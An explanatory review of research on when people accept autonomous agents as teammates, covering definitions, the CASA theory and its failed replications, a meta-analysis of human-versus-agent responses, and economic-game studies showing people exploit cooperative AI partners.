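# When people accept autonomous agents as partners, and how an agent's alignment with their values can be assessed

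## What does it mean to accept an agent as a partner?

Human-agent teaming is the study of groups in which people and autonomous software or robots depend on one another's work to reach a common goal. Some researchers call it human-autonomy teaming or human-AI teaming. The idea that a computer could be a team member, not just equipment, appeared in a NASA report and in computer science papers of the 1990s. Experiments with people were few at first but became numerous as machine learning improved. Much of this research examines when people accept such a machine as a partner. Judging whether the machine deserves that acceptance requires separate evidence.

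People accept an autopilot as an instrument. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares it with a drone that replaces a pilot's trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases, yet Lyons and colleagues expect the pilot to use the autopilot without hesitation and recoil from the drone. The autopilot does a fixed job that the pilot can easily verify, following a set heading and altitude. The drone has to work out what to do when the mission changes, and the pilot has to believe that it will help when needed. This is their judgement of how pilots would react, and no experiment supports it.

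In one widely used laboratory version of the wingman, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly a simulated drone together to photograph targets, and each needs information from the others. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a software agent took one of the three roles. Those teams did as well as teams of human novices and worse than teams with an expert in one role. They also volunteered less information. This is a failure for a partner but not for an autopilot, because nobody expects an autopilot to notice what a colleague is about to need.

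### The basic terms

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that pursues goals and chooses its own actions with limited human direction. In a human-agent team, at least one person and one agent depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies, adds that the members divide responsibilities and keep coordinating and negotiating.

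Interdependence is the degree to which each party needs the other's actions to do its own part. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four kinds of it from the psychology of human teams:

- Pooled: the members each contribute to the result without interacting.
- Sequential: one member must act before the next can, as when software labels an image and a person then accepts or rejects the label.
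- Reciprocal: two members go back and forth, like players passing a ball.
- Intensive: everyone works on the task at once as a unit, like the drone crew.

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. Researchers can observe it in choices (behavioural trust) or ask about it in a questionnaire (subjective trust). Calibrated trust matches what the agent can and will do. A pilot's trust is badly calibrated if they refuse a dependable drone or follow an unreliable one into danger.

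People judge others mainly on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Competence is about ability, including intelligence, skill and efficacy, while warmth is about intent and includes friendliness, sincerity and morality. The doubts about the autonomous wingman concern warmth at least as much as competence, since the pilot wants to know whether the drone will come to the rescue as well as whether it can fly. Warmth may not apply to machines at all. Lyons and colleagues recount an older argument that automation has no intentions, so anyone who credits it with benevolence is really judging its designer. But they expect people to begin attributing intentions to machines themselves as the machines gain autonomy.

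Values, goals and preferences are easy to confuse. Values are lasting priorities that guide decisions, goals are what those priorities imply in a given task, and preferences rank the available options. Suppose a person and a robot search a burning building. The person values human life, including the rescuers' lives. The goal may then be to clear the upper floor before the stairs become impassable, and the preference may be for the east staircase over the west one. The person and the robot can disagree about the staircase and agree on everything else. They can also choose the same staircase for different reasons, the robot because it is shorter and the person because it is safer, so a single shared choice is little evidence of shared values.

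Research on teams has mostly dealt with goals, and even goal alignment is loosely defined. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report mainly about military teams, says that teammates need aligned goals but acknowledges that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear." Its working definition is that teammates understand the overall goal and that their individual goals may differ but must not conflict.

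### Calling, cooperating, relying

A person can accept an agent as a partner in at least three senses. They can call it a teammate. They can cooperate with it when that means giving something up, such as a payoff that the agent could not have stopped them from taking. Or they can rely on it by handing over part of the task and acting on the result.

People can call an agent a partner, make sacrifices to cooperate with it, or rely on it without doing the other two, because each depends on different things. Using the label requires no sacrifice, and people may do so simply because of how someone introduced the machine. Willingness to make sacrifices depends on what the person expects from the agent in return, or thinks they owe it. This willingness shows most clearly in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. Someone may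 happily call an agent a teammate and still take advantage of it once money is at stake. Reliance depends mainly on whether the agent is good at the job and on what else is available.

The autopilot is the clearest case of reliance without partnership. A subtler case comes from an experiment, cited by Lyons and colleagues, with a path planner for drones. When participants could see why the planner wanted to change a drone's route, their compliance doubled but no longer correlated with trust, as it had earlier. Being able to inspect the reason may have meant that they no longer needed to trust the planner in order to follow it.

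People may also rely on an agent because they have to. In some experiments with the cooking game *Overcooked*, the person and the agent each control only some of the steps, so the person can't finish a dish without the agent. Because the researchers' division of the steps forces this reliance, it isn't evidence of what the person thinks of the agent.

People can feel that they and an agent are a team without performing better. In the first of two experiments in *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, people who considered their partner a teammate showed better affect and behaviour than people who considered it a tool, but the team structure made no significant difference to performance. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared teams of different make-up in a simulated emergency-response task. Members' sense that the team thought as a unit did not predict how well it performed, and all-human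 teams scored below mixed ones. Feeling like a team may still be useful, since people who like working with an agent may stay with it longer, but it is a poor proxy for the other measures.

### Where reviewers draw the line

*Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) reviews 76 articles. To be included, an article had to involve at least one person and one agent working interdependently toward a common goal. The agent had to have a distinct role on the team that a person would otherwise have to fill, and real latitude to act.

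O'Neill and colleagues used a ten-level scale from research on automation to describe how much latitude an agent has. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or narrows them down. At level 5 it chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 upward it acts without asking, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. They counted a system as an agent from level 5 upward, and classed levels 5 and 6 as partial autonomy and levels 7 to 10 as high autonomy.

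A planner that lists three routes is a tool, while one that picks a route and waits for approval can be a teammate. People do seem to notice this difference, even though it looks small. In *Is it me or is it us*, a preregistered experiment, 94 participants worked with agents of no, partial and high autonomy. When the agent had partial autonomy rather than none, participants perceived more interdependence, a more distinct role for the agent and a stronger team identity, and they were more willing to see it as a team member rather than a tool. All four results are perceptions, so they are evidence of whether people regard an agent as a teammate, but not of whether they cooperate with it or rely on it.

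O'Neill and colleagues' definition also requires people to recognise the agent as a team member; without this recognition, there is no human-autonomy team. This rule is unsuitable for studying when people accept agents, because it makes acceptance part of the definition and so excludes any experiment in which everybody rejected the agent. In practice, O'Neill and colleagues selected studies for their review by the agent's level of autonomy and the structure of the task, both of which a reader can code without knowing how participants saw the agent. It is cleaner to define the team by who depends on whom and to measure recognition separately.

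The 76 articles also cover a narrow range of work settings. All of them report simulations, and 57 use military or emergency scenarios. The reviewers excluded physical robots because a body may change how people react. Field studies were eligible, but none met the criteria. The searches ended in May 2020, before conversational language models came into wide use.

### What makes an agent seem like a teammate

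*An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) defines teammate-likeness as the extent to which a person perceives an agent as an altruistic, communicative and interdependent partner "rather than simply an instrumental tool." Because this depends on the person's perception, two operators can disagree about whether the same machine is a teammate or a tool. The model has six dimensions, which Lyons and colleagues later linked to research on human teams.

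- Agency is the capability and authority to act when and how the agent determines. A hammer has none. An agent that can choose or recommend a course of action has some, and one that can decline an order has more. In a survey on autonomous weapons that Lyons and colleagues cite, most respondents thought such robots should be able to refuse orders that break rules of engagement.
- Benevolence is the belief that the agent has one's interests at heart and will act on them. In an experiment on robots' stated intentions, people rated a robot higher on benevolence and integrity when its stated intent was self-sacrifice than when it was something else. They were judging a statement and had not yet seen the robot sacrifice anything.
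- Interdependence here means perceived interdependence: the person has to notice that the two need each other, as they would when pushing a heavy box together.
- Communication richness is the range of social and emotional cues that pass between the two, beyond task data. More is not always better. One study found that an agent's rapport-building behaviour shaped people's impressions more through its close fit to what the person had just done than through its frequency.
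- Synchrony depends on shared mental models, that is, on matching pictures of the task and of each other's strengths and roles. With these, teammates can anticipate one another. The software agent in the drone crew was weak on exactly this.
- Team focus is attention to the team and its relationships beyond what the immediate task demands. It is the dimension furthest from ordinary engineering requirements.

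Some evidence supports the model, but it is indirect. When researchers asked workers about intelligent technology they had used, about a third called it a teammate, and the six dimensions featured prominently in the reasons people gave. So did "humanness," but the researchers could not tell whether respondents meant something more by it or were summarizing the six dimensions. Rating scales for the dimensions came later, and the first test of whether they predict commitment to a technology used written descriptions of machines rather than actual machines.

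Lyons and colleagues think that whether an agent has to seem human depends on the combination of its autonomy and its interdependence with people. Paro, a companion robot in the form of a baby seal, draws strong social responses with little of either. Robots in a manufacturing cell exchange parts with a worker, who doesn't need to think of them as human for the work to go smoothly. The autonomous wingman is high in both autonomy and interdependence. They argue that the person working with it has to see it as having something like humanness and goodwill, because otherwise they would constantly monitor and second-guess it. This is a hypothesis, and it is where other researchers begin to object to the word "teammate."

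### The dispute over the word

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people treat computers and robots, challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. They asked whether a robot could meet the requirements identified in the literature on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so robots may prove untrustworthy and people will reject them from their teams. Groom and Nass recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of humans and robots.

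The argument's final prediction, that people will reject machines as teammates, doesn't follow from the claim that machines lack the qualities a teammate needs. People may well accept a machine that has none of these qualities, even if it doesn't deserve to be accepted. The workers who called their technology a teammate are evidence against at least the broadest form of the prediction. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has objected to the word "teammate" along these lines, because it misleads designers and users. A designer who takes it literally may build a face and a voice where a better display would have been more useful, and a user who does so may stop checking the output.

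The National Academies committee defends calling an agent a teammate by using a definition that requires few human qualities. An agent is a teammate if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The committee points out that people form good teams with dogs without considering them people or equals in rank. Calling an agent a teammate takes no authority away from the humans, because who controls whom depends on the mission and is a separate question from who is on the team. Wang and colleagues, writing from inside the research field, take the same view of control. They want agents to stay under human supervision and to defer complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts.

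This reply answers the charge that teaming implies human-like design or a loss of control. The committee agrees with the critics about human-like design and calls it misleading to encourage anthropomorphism. The reply is weaker against Groom and Nass. The committee labels these passages as its own opinion, and its list of open research gaps includes the limits of teaming with a machine that can predict behaviour but does not understand other minds. The comparison with dogs helps only partly here, because handlers and dogs train together for a long time and the dog's tasks are narrow, whereas the case for autonomous agents depends on their coping with situations that nobody specified in advance.

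Much of the disagreement arises because people use "team" in two senses. The committee uses it for a structure of roles and dependence, while others use it for a relationship. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, for example, reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, combined with social bonding. A machine can meet the structural definition as soon as it is installed, but Groom and Nass doubted that it could meet the relational one. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* tries to avoid the choice by proposing a third metaphor, the sidekick, which both does work and helps others do theirs. The paper applies the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and reports that it yielded design considerations the other metaphors had missed. That is a reason for designers to use the metaphor, but it doesn't show how users would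 regard a sidekick.

### What the experiments put to the test

Experimenters have used the word "team" freely. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and ended with 53 papers that report 54 experimental studies. They sorted the studies by interdependence, whether members could swap roles, leadership and pattern of communication. Five types of team covered 42 of the studies.

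| Type of team | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Leadership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one agent | Sequential | One member throughout | The agent suggests a label for a photograph and the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Shared | Two people and an agent photograph targets from an aircraft |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one agent | Reciprocal | One member throughout | Each controls different cooking steps in *Overcooked* |
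| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one agent | Reciprocal | Shared | Both drive cars and score goals in the game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Shared | Three or four people and an agent agree on quiz answers |

A third of the studies put an assistant beside a person who makes the final decision and could have done the whole task alone. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how such an agent is more than a tool. They add to this group the seven "equanimity" studies, in which the person and the agent do the same job, because the field's own definitions require unique and complementary capabilities. Applying those definitions strictly would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46%.

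The percentage combines two groups that fail for very different reasons. An assistant that labels photographs is nothing like a partner. The *Rocket League* agent lacks only a role of its own, and in most other respects it is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a teammate, since it can take the ball and the human player has to let it. Those seven studies may be among the more useful for understanding acceptance.

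One member is often in command, and not only in studies of the assistant type. In 29 of the 54 studies, one member leads from start to finish. People manage others in 20 studies, and agents do so in two. Agents advise in 32 studies, and people do so in four. An experiment in which the person can overrule every suggestion is a reasonable test of reliance, but it gives the person little occasion to sacrifice anything in order to cooperate, because the agent has nothing at stake.

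The proportions are approximate because one author did the screening and coding alone, and the search phrase excluded papers that use only the terms "human-agent team" or "human-autonomy team". The warning about transfer does not depend on these proportions. Hughes and Habli point out that a lesson about shared leadership from *Rocket League* has no obvious use in a photograph-labelling task where the person always decides, even though papers on both tasks would report their findings as being about human-AI teams.

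## Do people respond to agents as they respond to other people?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Participants often treated the computer as people in the original experiments had treated each other. Nass and Byron Reeves concluded that people apply social rules to computers automatically, a theory they called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. If they were right, much of what psychologists know about human teams should also apply to teams that include agents.

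On this theory, people can respond socially to a computer without believing that it has feelings. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures gave off social signals, so people evolved fast, unconscious reactions to them and have had no time to evolve an exception for machines. Reeves and Nass distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that an object has human traits, which takes effort to maintain. They also claimed that everybody reacts this way, whatever their age or experience with computers.

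One rule researchers have tested is returning favours. Fogg and Nass (1997) reported in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them before than to a different computer.

### The blue team

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes the experiment closest to the question of partnership. In it, 56 undergraduates each ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight, a mirror and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then saw a computer's ranking and exchanged remarks with the computer about every item before making a final ranking. The computer derived its ranking from the student's by a fixed rule (for example, it moved the student's second item to fifth place), so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. The computer's remarks were also the same for every student.

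Only the instructions varied. The experimenters told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and told the rest that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". They also told half the students in each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and told the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

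The shared evaluation affected everything the researchers measured. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its ranking. The team label had no detectable effect. The test statistic, F, is usually around 1 when a manipulation has no effect. For the feeling of being a team, F was 12.46 for the shared evaluation and 0.88 for the label. For the change in rankings, it was 10.80 for the shared evaluation and 0.23 for the label.

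Nass and colleagues call the shared evaluation "interdependence", though it only tied the student's outcome to the computer's and didn't make either need the other's actions any more than before. They suggest that a label may work only when it leads people to feel dependent on each other. Later writers have sometimes got this backwards. For example, *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review that covers on-screen characters in self-help programmes, attributes the effect to the shared team colour.

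The experiment is weaker evidence for CASA than it looks. It had no condition with a human partner, so the claim that a computer teammate has the same effects as a human one depends on a comparison with older studies. Students who expected a joint evaluation also had good reason to say that they were "working together", whatever they felt about the machine. Two of the three questions in the cooperation score also appear in the score for openness to influence, so these are not two independent findings. The change in rankings is the best evidence because it measures behaviour, but students who expected to share the computer's evaluation may simply have paid more attention to its advice.

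### Familiar machines

Researchers have since repeated a different study from the same programme, on politeness. In the original 1994 study, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer rated it more kindly, as people do when someone asks for feedback face to face. In interviews afterwards they denied having been polite, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, which is partly why the effect looked automatic.

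*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the 1994 comparison using the original scripts, with 132 participants instead of 20. The original averages were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. In the replication, both were 5.7. Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty, because hardly anyone in the early 1990s had met a computer that behaved socially in any way, while today's students have grown up with them. She notes that studies tend to find social responses to newer technology but not to familiar technology.

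The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* fits this account. Adults aged 18 to 29 showed no effect, while older adults did, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Many people in that age group were probably students when Nass was recruiting students. Reeves and Nass had said that age and experience make no difference, and a reaction inherited from distant ancestors shouldn't depend on when someone was born.

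Heyselaar points out another possible explanation, that participants now assume all computers are connected and so were polite on both. This fits her results, since both her averages match the "polite" average of 1994. The original effect may also have been partly luck. Studies with very few participants tend to overestimate the effects they find, and Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, argue that small samples are common in research on people and robots. They describe a looser replication with a robot and 107 participants, which also found no politeness effect.

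None of these studies repeated the teammate experiment, so a shared evaluation may well still make people feel like a team with a computer. But there is now less support for the general claim that the response is automatic and the same for everyone.

### Believing that the partner is human

The main rival to CASA is the Threshold Model of Social Influence, which comes from research on virtual reality, where a figure on the screen can be either an agent or an avatar controlled by a person. In this model, a figure that people believe to be human influences them however crudely it moves, while an agent has to behave realistically to have the same influence. If the two behave equally realistically, believing that a figure is human still affects deliberate responses, such as deciding whether to help, but not low-level reactions such as flinching.

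Testing this requires partners that behave identically, so that participants differ only in whether they think they are dealing with a person. An earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) compared avatars with agents and found that avatars had more influence. But it combined feelings, judgements, performance and bodily reactions into a single measure, which hides the distinction the theory depends on.

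*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) analysed each kind of response separately. The review screened 11,456 records and found 162 studies in which people dealt with either an agent or a human in the same task. The partner's role and performance were held constant, and only voice and appearance could differ. The review pooled 146 of these studies, which gave 468 results on 23 kinds of response. Some of the "human" partners were actors with scripts, or programs that participants took for people, which is acceptable because the comparison concerns what participants believed.

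The studies measured outcomes in points, dollars and seconds, so Zhou and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, with a correction for small samples. A negative value in the table means people showed less of the response to an agent than to a human. For example, if people give a human stranger \$4 on average, with a standard deviation of \$2, a g of −0.65 means they give an agent \$2.70 on average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

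| Response | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 0% |
| Agency attribution | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 | 95% |
| Responsibility attribution | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 | 82% |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 | 78% |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 | 88% |
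| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 | 77% |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 | 46% |

Prosocial behaviour means voluntary acts that benefit the partner, such as sharing money or adapting to the partner's point of view in a joint task. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. Agency attribution is the belief that the partner acts intentionally, and responsibility attribution is giving the partner credit or blame for what happens. Task performance is how well the participant does the task.

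The last column shows the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than from chance, and 75% counts as high. In the few studies that measured generosity, people were less generous to agents than to people by similar amounts. Opinions of agents varied a great deal from study to study, so the average for likeability, for instance, doesn't describe a typical result.

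A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. For behavioural trust, any difference is probably very small, because the interval excludes even a gap that would conventionally count as small. Zhou and colleagues also found that the behavioural trust data fit "no difference" about 13 times better than "some difference". For subjective trust, the fit was less than three times better, so people may still say they trust agents slightly less than they trust humans.

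Neither theory predicted this pattern. If people always treated computers as social actors, they would be as generous to an agent as to a person, and they aren't. The Threshold Model explains this difference better because giving is deliberate. But taking a risk on a partner is also deliberate, and people treated agents and humans alike when doing so. They also treated them alike in strategic choices in economic games (−0.09). People seem to distinguish between agents and humans when an act benefits the partner, but not when it uses the partner's contribution.

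### What changes the size of the gap

Zhou and colleagues then looked for moderators, meaning features of a study that go with a larger or smaller gap. They found reliable moderators mostly for the gap in people's opinions of the partner. No characteristic of the participants, such as age, sex or continent, explained the differences with any certainty.

| Response | Condition with the larger gap | g | Condition with the smaller gap | g |
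|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | Agent and human look different | −0.54 | They look the same | −0.06 |
| Competence | Agent and human look different | −0.61 | They look the same | −0.17 |
| Competence | Physical agent | −0.67 | Virtual agent | −0.23 |
| Competence | Face to face | −0.71 | Through a computer | −0.28 |
| Agency attribution | Face to face | −1.25 | Through a computer | −0.37 |
| Responsibility attribution | Imagined interaction | −0.63 | Real-time interaction | −0.19 |
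| Relational qualities, such as rapport and empathy | Imagined interaction | −0.71 | Real-time interaction | 0.08 |

When the two partners looked the same, knowing that one was a machine had no clear effect on how likeable or competent participants found it. Much of the gap in those ratings may therefore be a reaction to how robots and on-screen figures look. The estimate for competence is too uncertain to rule out a remaining gap.

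The effects of appearance, physical form and face-to-face contact are hard to separate, because someone who meets a robot in a room is dealing face to face with a physical agent that looks unlike a person. Zhou and colleagues had too few studies to test several moderators together, so we cannot tell from these figures whether giving a robot a more human face would change how people respond to it, or whether people expect less of machines they can see moving about.

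In some studies, participants who read a description of a robot or chatbot and imagined dealing with it expected much less rapport and empathy from it than from a person, while participants who actually interacted with one noticed no difference. Responsibility followed the same pattern, but in that comparison every imagined interaction took place online, every real one took place in a laboratory, and there were only three real ones. Research that relies on written descriptions, like the first test of the teammate-likeness scales, may therefore measure people's ideas about agents more than their reactions to them.

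Agents were much less likeable than humans in games (−0.83, from only four studies) and in customer service (−0.59), but not in teaching or conversation. People were more satisfied with an agent than with a human as an opponent (0.49), and equally satisfied with either on their own side.

### Which agents and situations the studies cover

All the interactions in the meta-analysis involved one person and one partner, so it contains no evidence about larger teams. In those teams, people may copy how others treat an agent or side with other humans against it. Most of the studies were single sessions in a laboratory or online, mainly with participants from Western countries.

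Results from a single session can be misleading. Freeland Fisher's *The human advantage we're not leveraging* describes an experiment in which first-year students spent two weeks texting daily with a friendly chatbot, texting with a randomly assigned fellow student, or writing short journal entries. Chatting with either partner felt good in the moment, much as in the single sessions, but after the two weeks only the students who had texted with a person were meaningfully less lonely. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* notes that the chatbot seemed to ease negative mood, and the researchers don't claim that it did harm.

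Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and pooled studies published between 2003 and 2024. None of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most agents in the pooled studies ran on fixed rules or older machine learning, or had a hidden human operator, so the averages reflect how people responded before they could hold a fluent conversation with a machine.

Newer results conflict with some of these findings. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier) reproduces the abstract of a laboratory experiment with a guessing game in which the best choice depends on how far ahead the other players think. People changed their strategy against language models, choosing lower numbers than they did against humans, often the zero that game theory prescribes. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports lower trust, fairness and cooperation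 when an AI makes decisions on a person's behalf. That AI stands between two people and isn't a partner in its own right, so the result doesn't directly contradict the finding on behavioural trust.

Research on customers, most of it outside Zhou's selection, suggests a general but modest dislike of automated agents. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to automated and human service agents across 327 studies with 281,954 participants, by Aalborg University's count. Customers reacted more negatively to the automated ones, though less so than researchers had assumed, according to *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026). *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), which covered 95 articles, also found less favourable responses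 on average. These results provide little evidence about teammates, because a customer wants something from a service agent and owes it nothing.

Zhou's meta-analysis is a preprint from September 2025, marked as submitted for peer review. In February 2026 its online record showed a single version and no journal reference, and no journal version appears to have come out since. The studies it covers had all passed peer review. The analysis was not preregistered, and the responses were sorted into 23 kinds after they had been seen. Its data and code are provided, and its main results held when outliers were removed and the calculation was changed in other ways.

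### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people grant a well-performing agent the same instrumental value (usefulness for an end) as a human, but less intrinsic value (mattering for its own sake). They infer the equal instrumental value from equal behavioural trust and task performance, and the lower intrinsic value from people's lower generosity, moral engagement and opinions of the agent.

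Participants did equally well with human and machine partners, as expected, because the studies selected for the meta-analysis held the partner's performance constant. The finding that they trusted both equally is more informative, because they could have refused to rely on a machine that was just as good. But people may rely on a colleague because they believe the colleague has good intentions, and on an agent because it has been accurate so far, and these choices would look the same in the data.

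Participants rated agents as clearly less competent than humans who performed equally well. Zhou and colleagues count this among the signs of lower intrinsic value, but competence is about usefulness, so the ratings belong on the instrumental side and weaken the claim that agents and humans have equal instrumental value. That claim could still hold if people say an agent is less capable but use it anyway, or if the low ratings are mostly a reaction to appearance, as the moderator results suggest.

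Agents' lower likeability is also poor evidence about intrinsic value, because the difference nearly disappears when human and agent partners look alike. Attributions of agency and responsibility are beliefs about what a machine is. A person can correctly believe that a robot acts without intention and deserves no blame without having decided how much the robot matters.

Generosity and moral engagement provide the strongest evidence for the second half of the conclusion. This evidence comes from only nine and eight studies, respectively, though the studies agree with each other. Zhou and colleagues add an experiment with Cyberball, an online ball game in which some players leave another out. Participants compensated an excluded agent by throwing it the ball more often, but they did so less than participants in other studies did for an excluded human. So people seem to give agents some consideration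 for their own sake, but less than they give other people.

Even this may reflect a factual belief. Someone who keeps the money when the other party is a program may think nobody would enjoy it, and might share with a machine they thought could benefit. The meta-analysis can't separate the two explanations, but experiments with economic games can vary whether people think anyone would gain from their generosity.

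A more cautious conclusion is that people will rely on an agent as much as on an equally good human, but will do less for its benefit. Doing less for a partner makes teamwork harder. These studies count adapting to a partner's point of view as prosocial behaviour, and people need to do it in joint tasks such as carrying a table through a door. Zhou and colleagues add that people give agents less responsibility for the outcome, so a person who works with one may be blamed for the agent's part as well as their own.

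## When do people cooperate with an agent, and when do they exploit it?

Zhou and colleagues found that people do less for agents than for other people. This may be because they expect less in return or because they care less about what the agent gets. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have people play games, mostly social dilemmas, for small amounts of money.

### A worked dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect (refuse to cooperate). One version pays these points:

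| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Suppose a player thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating then earns the player 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 points on average, and defecting earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. For any probability p that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore always earns 1 + p more, and this advantage grows as the player becomes more confident that the partner will cooperate.

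Anyone who cooperates anyway must care about something other than their own points. When the partner has an 80% chance of cooperating, a player who cooperates earns 1.8 fewer points on average, and the partner earns 3.2 more (3.4 instead of 0.2). Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for a player who values each of the partner's points at more than about 0.56 of one of their own.

People tend to cooperate more when they expect their partner to cooperate, even though defecting against a cooperative partner earns the most. They seem to be reciprocating cooperation they expect to receive. When people cooperate little with a machine, they may expect it to defect and see nothing to reciprocate, or they may expect it to cooperate and choose to exploit it. Asking players to predict what the machine will do helps distinguish these explanations. If they expect as much cooperation from a machine as from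 a human but still cooperate less with it, the more likely reason is that they care less about the machine's outcome or feel less obliged to it.

### Exploiting a benevolent machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used this method in nine experiments with almost 2,000 people. In the first four, each participant played one game once, for points worth two cents each, against an anonymous person or an AI agent, and predicted the other player's choice. The agent cooperated as often as people did in the same role, and the researchers truthfully told participants that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

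In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who chooses either 70 each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 70 each, two defectors get 30 each, and a lone defector gets 100 while the other player gets nothing. Chicken is similar, except that two defectors get nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and a defector gets 50 whatever the other player does.

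| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. The second players in the Trust game provide the clearest evidence, because they already knew the first player had cooperated and didn't have to predict anything. Defecting gained them 60 cents and cost the other player \$1.40. A quarter of them defected when the other player was a person, compared with two thirds when it was the AI.

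Participants who expected cooperation also cooperated less often with the AI than with a human in the prisoner's dilemma (54% versus 71%) and Chicken (57% versus 73%), but these results are much weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and neither result would have been statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

Stag Hunt tests whether people want to beat the machine even at their own expense, because someone who defects against a cooperative AI finishes 50 points ahead of it but gives up 50 points of their own. Few people defected. First players in the Trust game, who also stood to gain from cooperation, treated the AI like a human too. Zhou and colleagues may have found almost no average gap in strategic choices partly because cooperating is sometimes in a player's own interest. Participants who cooperated with the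 AI more often cited their own interest, while those who cooperated with a human more often cited mutual benefit, which fits this explanation.

Cooperating first in the Trust game may also be selfish, since the first player hopes to earn 70 points instead of 30. In Karpus and colleagues' last experiment, the other player takes a risk as a kindness, with no prospect of gain. The participant then either splits the money, \$1 each, or keeps \$2 and leaves the other player with nothing. When the other player was a person, 43% of participants split the money, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Participants who kept the full \$2 also felt less guilty if the other player was an AI.

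This differs from ordinary prejudice against outsiders. In the same kinds of games, people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect those members to cooperate less, but these participants expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would.

### Whether anybody gets the machine's points

People may not see keeping money from a program as exploitation, because the program can't spend it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines for *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023). The studies' instructions differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. The researchers then varied this in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants gave the machine's payoff substantially more weight, and returned its favours more, when they knew that a human would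 receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. When the instructions didn't specify who, if anyone, would receive the earnings, participants showed only weak concern for the machine.

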